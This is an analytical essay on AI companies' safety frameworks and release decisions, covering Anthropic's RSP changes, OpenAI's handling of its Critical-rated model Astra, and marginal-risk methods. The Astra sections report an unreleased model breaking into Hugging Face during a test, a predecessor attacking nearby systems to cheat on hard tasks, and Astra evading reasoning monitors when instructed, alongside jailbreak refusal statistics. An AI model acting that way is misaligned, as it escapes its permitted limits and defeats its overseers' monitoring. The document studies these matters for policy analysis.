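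The word "uniquely" in Meta's 2025 policy is a problem because once one available model makes an attack possible, no later model can do so uniquely, however dangerous it is. The same test would clear both of Parfit's gunmen. Meta revised the policy in April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the 2025 wording shows how the argument entered company policy but may not reflect what Meta requires today.

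### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's change was larger. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy a dangerous model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But the policy always allowed exceptions, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

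Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make attackers, even well-funded ones, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

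According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), what rivals would do matters mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

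Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The old policy also seemed to call for some protection that no company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

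Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, was worried about honesty. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

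These reasons support different remedies. If a threshold distorts a company's testing, outsiders could do the testing. If a security standard is impossible to meet, the company could promise to meet the best achievable one. Only the collective action problem is a reason to make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

### Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out Anthropic's promises about rivals and covers three scenarios. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, as current on 2 December.

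| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
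| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The replaceability argument fails when no rival is about to release the same thing, and Anthropic accepts that it then has to wait. But it promises to wait only as long as it has the lead, so a competitor that is catching up could end the delay even if the danger is unchanged.

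In the second scenario, Anthropic could not use the other excuse, that a careless developer would gain from its delay. This scenario requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless company is enough to rule it out. The third scenario is the easiest to trigger and requires the least of Anthropic. For example, it would apply if a rival had a better misuse classifier and Anthropic could build one as cheaply.

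The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that was excellent at helping criminals but poor at research would not trigger either of the first two scenarios, although Anthropic's separate promises about chemical and biological weapons would still apply.

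None of the scenarios requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation that the collective action argument describes. In that situation, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Since the promises require clear or strong evidence, the company is free to continue when it is unsure.

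Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead.

### Criticism and defence of the change

At first Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubted that people would react the same way if Anthropic admitted high risk in a published report. They added that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

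They became more favourable after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the exit, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it admit its limits openly. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with a model, though the company still largely assesses its own work.

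Karnofsky went further and argued that the old promise was never a good idea, because binding commitments are hard to get right in a field that changes this fast. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The most damaging part is that people who believed the promise, including some who defended the company because of it, had relied on something Anthropic could rewrite before it became hard to keep. The arguments for version 3.0 may be sound, but they give outsiders less reason to rely on the promises in Appendix A.

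### How a shared baseline rises

When every company measures itself against the others, each step can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious AI-assisted attacks a year, and every developer follows the rule that a release may add no more than 10% to the existing number. The first release brings the total to 110. The next developer measures from 110, so it may add 11. After five releases there are 161 attacks a year, and after twenty there are

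100 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 673.

Nobody broke the rule, and every developer could truthfully report a modest increase. The example assumes that each release uses its full allowance and that defences never improve, so real growth could be much slower. But the rule's flaw doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Each release raises the baseline for the next developer, much as each bandit in Glover's village took only one more bean from a bowl.

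A fixed baseline would solve the problem in principle. If all developers measured from the original 100 attacks and shared a single allowance of 10%, the total would stop at 110. But they would have to agree on who may use the allowance, which no company can settle alone. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial check, since they have to assess overall risk as well as the risk that its own models add. If a company reports only the risk its own models add, readers can't see how much the overall risk has risen.

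### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg identified a different problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). When several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, the one that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimates its value. Suppose that a model is in fact too dangerous to release, and that five developers with equivalent models each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

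1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

To bring the 41% back down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its chance of error to about 2%. Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors overlap and the true figure is between 10% and 41%.

The unilateralist's curse makes the replaceability argument's forecast more plausible, because with enough developers somebody probably will release the same thing. But it also makes a rival's release poor evidence that releasing was wise, since the first company to go ahead may be the one that made a mistake. A policy that lets companies relax their safeguards after such a release can spread one company's error to the whole industry.

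Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that parties in this position share their evidence, or give some weight to the fact that others with similar information have held back. If a developer is the only one that thinks a model is safe, it should become less confident. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a procedure for AI companies based on a similar idea. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, and the others learn of it and pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. In the simplest version, only public pressure enforces these pauses.

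### If the careful company stops

Anthropic replies to these objections that stopping would let careless rivals set the pace. That is a good reason to stay in business, but a much weaker reason to release any particular capability. A company can train advanced models and sell access to most of their capabilities while still making them refuse to help with biological weapons, as Anthropic does.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. An enforceable agreement can help everyone in that situation. Karnofsky had already rejected the comparison because he thought some companies not far behind would treat another's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

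A company's willingness to take advantage of a rival's pause does not show that the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is wrong, since a player in that dilemma would do the same. To rule out an agreement, Karnofsky would need to show that some rivals prefer racing even when everyone else is willing to stop. Such rivals may exist, but he named no companies.

Amodei (2026) replies more hopefully that good examples spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic probably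 deserves some of the credit, but governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

If examples are that powerful, bad ones should spread too. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without copying its new reports. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic go further, arguing that the company has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

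### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Rivals now catch up faster. Meta released OPT-175B, its answer to GPT-3, in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI had described GPT-3. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, four months later. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. If a rival were certain to release the same capability after three months, abstaining in the fraud example would prevent 300 of the 2,400 frauds, or an eighth.

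But these gaps measure how quickly rivals match a model after its release, not how long they would have taken without it. A release shows competitors what is possible, and they can train their own models on the released model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A company that points to how quickly others matched its model may therefore be citing an effect of its own decision to release it. General benchmarks also don't show whether a rival's model is equally good at the dangerous task or has equally weak safeguards.

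Events in 2026 tested the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down. In February, Karnofsky did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any leading company slow down significantly. By the end of July, OpenAI had paused training after one of its models broke into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay.

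These delays don't clearly disprove Karnofsky's prediction, because they lasted only weeks and mostly followed security failures. But they show that a leading developer can stop briefly without losing its position. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

Amodei also proposed that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more cautious the company thinks it could be if its rivals had to wait too.

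## How do AI companies decide whether to release a model?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a safety framework. A company that follows one chooses which harms to track, sets the level of ability at which it considers a model dangerous, tests the model, adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk, decides whether to release the model, and publishes some of its reasoning. People who work for the company make the decisions at nearly every step. Anthropic also commits to weighing the benefits of release. Companies also consider their rivals' plans.

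The frameworks are mostly voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, covers new legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026.

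OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of the company's leaders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose its directors.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose harms and thresholds | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | Board approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust |
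| Test the model | Staff write a Capabilities Report on each covered model | Staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Judge the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group, using a Safeguards Report | The same experts, in the same Risk Report |
| Weigh the benefits | No separate step | Risk-benefit determination in the Risk Report |
| Decide | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the Board and the trust |
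| Publish | Test results and reasoning for major releases | A redacted Risk Report |

### Which harms count

OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the ability to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021. And it must either happen immediately or be impossible to repair.

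OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It also studies nuclear and radiological risks but has not set thresholds for them. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it thought the risk did not fit its criteria, and it now addresses political manipulation through its usage policies.

Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can

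- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon;
- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
- automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself.

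Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so a model could reach OpenAI's highest level for hacking without crossing any threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic can still add other threats to its Risk Reports, and it can pause for reasons the policy does not mention.

### Thresholds and tests

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In hacking, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given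 only a goal.

Under its framework, OpenAI may not release a model it rates High without adequate safeguards. A model it rates Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

These thresholds partly avoid the problem of a baseline that rises with every release, because they compare new models with the technology of a fixed year. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what people could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a comparison, for new kinds of weapon, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group takes rivals' models into account when it judges safeguards, which brings back the moving baseline.

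Some thresholds are vague about how much help is too much. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biology does not specify whether a model must enable every novice to make a weapon or only one in 10,000. If a model had a million novice users, it could create a million potential attackers or a hundred, depending on the interpretation.

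OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts. The tests use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses, because a determined criminal will look for ways around refusals. Staff put the results in the Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group considers the scores but is not bound by them when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

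OpenAI treats the test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. This is sensible, but a lower bound is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. The critique recommended adding a safety margin, so that a model just below the threshold would be treated as having crossed it, but OpenAI's framework does not include one.

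Anthropic has had similar trouble. It admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

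OpenAI's Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could cause severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and gives evidence of how well they work. It also has to estimate the remaining risk and state its own limitations.

OpenAI can address the risk of malicious use by arguing that malicious users will not be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests does little to show that the company vets its customers well.

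The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or narrower access. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique's main objection is that this standard doesn't specify how much assurance is required. Any safeguards that meet it are adequate by definition, so the phrase gives outsiders no criterion to check.

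Anthropic instead requires each Risk Report to explain whether, and if so why, the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. Suppose that a release, with all its safeguards, leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $200 billion, which is an expected harm of $200 million. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision would depend on whether 1 in 1,000 is small enough, and the framework doesn't give a figure. Under Anthropic's policy, the release might be justified if its benefits were worth $1 billion but not if they were worth $100 million.

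Anthropic's approach is more candid, because no useful model is free of risk and OpenAI's leaders surely consider benefits too. It is also easier to abuse. A company that expects its models to cure diseases can find a benefit large enough to outweigh almost any risk, and Anthropic estimates both itself. The policy also does not require it to say who gets the benefits and who bears the risks.

### Who makes the decision

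At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The April 2025 critique advised readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and predicted that neither the group nor the committee would stop a release it objected to. The framework can't disprove this prediction because it depends on how people behave.

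In August 2026, there was a dispute over who does the underlying analysis at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that both sides agreed that separate senior staff are responsible for areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well judge each danger better, but they could miss dangers that combine two fields.

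At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and any plans that depend on it, then inform the Board and the trust. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on its models' marginal risk being low, the Board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. The extra check is useful here because a company can use the marginal-risk argument to excuse a release it would otherwise call too dangerous.

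But Anthropic does not have to issue a Risk Report before each release. The reports cover models already in use as well as some internal ones, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases separately. The Board and the trust may therefore be approving an account of decisions the company has already carried out. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes an extra analysis of that model's risks.

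Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also demand a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come too late to affect the decision. At least 200 employees also see the full report, which is a useful safeguard because it would be hard to mislead them all about their own work.

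### Google DeepMind and Meta

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. It also covers harmful manipulation, meaning the systematic use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The two companies looked at much the same evidence but disagreed about whether a safety framework should cover this danger.

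When a Google model reaches one of the capability levels set for misuse, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company governance body must find the argument adequate before the model's general release. For models that are very good at AI research, Google also reviews large-scale internal use.

Under its February 2025 framework, since replaced by the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and worked backwards to what an attacker would need. A leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. This method focuses on complete attacks instead of test scores, but it works only for attacks that someone at Meta has thought of.

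### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule for Critical models for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, when one of its unreleased models, not Astra, broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face during a test.

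OpenAI extended its monitoring and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
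| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Formally classed Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI reported that it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public recently. Astra did well again, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

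The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. When OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) to ask for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

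Similar attempts tend to fail together, so the real figure could be lower. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so getting past the model's refusals is not enough. But the calculation shows why the company could not rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules on its own initiative. It gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. A week after the release, OpenAI updated its technical report on the model's safety, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that a lack of observed failures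 does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious weakness for any framework based on thresholds, since a company that underestimates a model will also give it too few safeguards.

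OpenAI restricted what Astra would do depending on the user. Most users could use it for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to members of Daybreak Blue, a trusted access programme for defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk faced more refusals. The company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

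### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI held back the largest Astra runs but continued smaller-scale development under stricter controls.

OpenAI can defend this on the wording of the framework, which required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. By the time it formally classed Astra as Critical, on 1 September, it could describe those safeguards, and it judged that Astra's met the standard.

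That defence is weaker because OpenAI settled the standard while it was preparing Astra for release. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to the critique published that month, OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models, and the Critical level for hacking sounded "extremely high". Astra reached it within 17 months. If OpenAI had written the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared Astra's safeguards with it. Instead, OpenAI issued the standard and its verdict on Astra in the same month, and outsiders had to trust both.

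The threshold still had some effect. OpenAI delayed its largest training run, used a lot of computing power for monitoring and kept Astra's most dangerous abilities from most users. But general release came 27 days after the first public warning. A reader of the 2025 framework might have expected a model rated "Critical" to stay inside the company for much longer.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the framework, but no third version appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI described safety cases with the rigour of those in aviation as a long-term aim, and was still working on a framework to make such documentation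 a rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. These documents add a good deal of detail about what OpenAI does but do not set new thresholds, so the April 2025 version of the framework seems to remain in force.

### Who should get access?

As Astra's release shows, a company has to decide whether to release a model and who gets which of its abilities. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Edward Kembery and Tom Reed criticise companies for deciding access case by case and without much evidence. They want each company to publish a "responsible access policy". Under this policy, the company would test what a model can do with different kinds of access, assess the risks that different groups of users pose, and commit in advance to conditions for granting and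 withdrawing access.

Their Access Assessment Matrix pairs each type of access with each type of user, so that the company has to make a separate decision for each combination. A simple version for Astra at its launch would look like this:

| Users | Astra with standard safeguards | Advanced hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Yes | No |
| Accounts judged higher-risk | Yes, with more refusals | No |
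| Defenders in Daybreak Blue | Yes | Later |
| Selected testers | Yes | Yes |

Filling in the table makes it easier to see that OpenAI announced Daybreak Blue would follow the testers, but didn't say what the testers would have to find, or fail to find, first. Under a policy of the kind Kembery and Reed propose, OpenAI would have published that condition before the launch and stated what would make it move a group back to "No".

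A company needs evidence to fill in the matrix, and it may know very little about its ordinary users. Even a vetted security firm can have a dishonest employee. Finer categories also mean more checks on honest people, including independent researchers with no organisation to vouch for them. Still, having to justify every cell makes it harder for a company to treat a release as a single yes-or-no decision.

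### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process.

The companies scored between 8% and 35%. They could improve a great deal by learning from one another, but even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, specified the abilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown dangers.

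The evaluation also criticised wording that leaves decisions to a company's discretion. In one of several examples, OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing of a model "if we deem" that a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible". Under that wording, OpenAI could release every model without outside testing and still follow its own rules.

Companies need some discretion. Nobody in 2023 could have written a sensible list of tests for Astra, and a rigid rule can force a company to do something pointless. Anthropic once ran its evaluations three days late because its staff wanted to improve them, which technically broke its policy but probably made the results better. Discretion becomes a problem when nobody outside the company can review how it is used. A company could keep its freedom to choose the tests and still commit to having independent experts run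 some of them.

OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangement, which is a pilot and did not exist when OpenAI released Astra.

The scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score poorly and still be careful. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added Risk Reports but dropped the implied promise to pause. Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, the first change would probably raise Anthropic's score and the second would probably lower it.

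### Fraud, sexual imagery and other everyday harms

None of these frameworks, which are meant to prevent mass death and economic collapse, would have stopped xAI from launching the Grok image editor that produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days. They don't cover fraud with cloned voices either. It would take about 37 million frauds the size of Deborah Del Mastro's to reach $200 billion, roughly the least that OpenAI could mean by "hundreds of billions". Even then, the losses might not meet OpenAI's other criteria, because they would build up gradually and criminals could already impersonate relatives before 2021.

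Companies cover these harms with other rules. Anthropic leaves them mainly to its Usage Policy, which lists what customers may not do, and to its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI has usage policies, a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and stricter limits on topics such as sexual content for users under 18. OpenAI also tests for everyday harms before release. The system card for Astra includes tests on difficult requests drawn from real use and on requests for help committing fraud.

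These rules matter to far more people than the frameworks do, but they give much less guidance on when a company should hold a product back. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and it doesn't commit the company to delay a launch if it expects, say, 10,000 frauds. In testing for everyday harms, OpenAI mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and found it as safe or safer, but that doesn't show that either model was safe enough.

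There is no technical reason for the gap. A company that sells cloned voices could estimate how many frauds its product will enable, decide how many would be too many, test its consent checks against people who try to cheat them, and name the person who can stop the launch. Most of this would be easier for fraud than for biological weapons, because fraud is common enough to count.

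## How is the added risk of a release measured?

A company that wants to count the frauds its voice-cloning tool enables has to leave out the ones that criminals would have committed anyway. What remains is the tool's marginal risk:

added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the tool − chance of success with the best alternative) × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 fake kidnapping calls a year. When an accomplice cries in the background, 1% of parents pay, so ten calls succeed. When the criminals use a cloned voice instead, 1.5% pay, so 15 succeed. The tool has added five successful frauds, and if each victim loses $5,400, as Deborah Del Mastro did, the added harm is $27,000 a year.

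The difference in brackets is the uplift. Researchers often report it as a ratio, which would be 1.5 here, but a ratio shows how much risk was added only if the starting chance is also given. Tripling a 20% chance adds 40 successes per hundred attempts, while tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds almost none.

The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a tool can change it. If cloning makes the calls so easy that criminals place 3,000 of them, 45 parents pay instead of ten. A study that measured only the chance of success per call would miss most of those 35 added frauds.

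### The choice of baseline

The result depends heavily on what counts as the best alternative.

| Best alternative | Its chance of success | Frauds the new tool adds per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| An accomplice's voice | 1% | 5 |
| An older cloning program | 1.3% | 2 |
| A rival's equally good program | 1.5% | 0 |

The tool is the same in every row. Its maker can truthfully report that releasing it adds no risk, and a critic can truthfully reply that voice-cloning technology as a whole has raised the number of frauds by half.

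For a single decision, the rival's program is the right comparison if the same criminals can use it, but this baseline rises with every release. The baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are fixed, but they can lead a company to withhold a model when doing so no longer protects anyone. A company could report the added risk against both kinds of baseline.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the company ran before launching its model Beam, using Kimi K3, a rival model with open weights, as the baseline. The trial tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning a hypothetical biological weapon on paper. The result was not statistically significant. Even a large trial that found no difference would have shown only that Beam was no more dangerous than Kimi K3, which could itself be dangerous.

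### The six steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) present the best-known method for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it to compare open-weight models with closed models or with older technology such as web search, and applied it in full to two misuses.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
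|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
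| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, from models adapted to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same tools | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | New safeguards will not affect models already released |

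Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a lot in the second. They also checked one earlier study for each of seven misuses: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven studies did not complete every step. For instance, some work on biological weapons showed that a model could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information was already on the internet.

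Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. A company that cites their finding as proof of low risk misreads it, because a study that didn't measure the added risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

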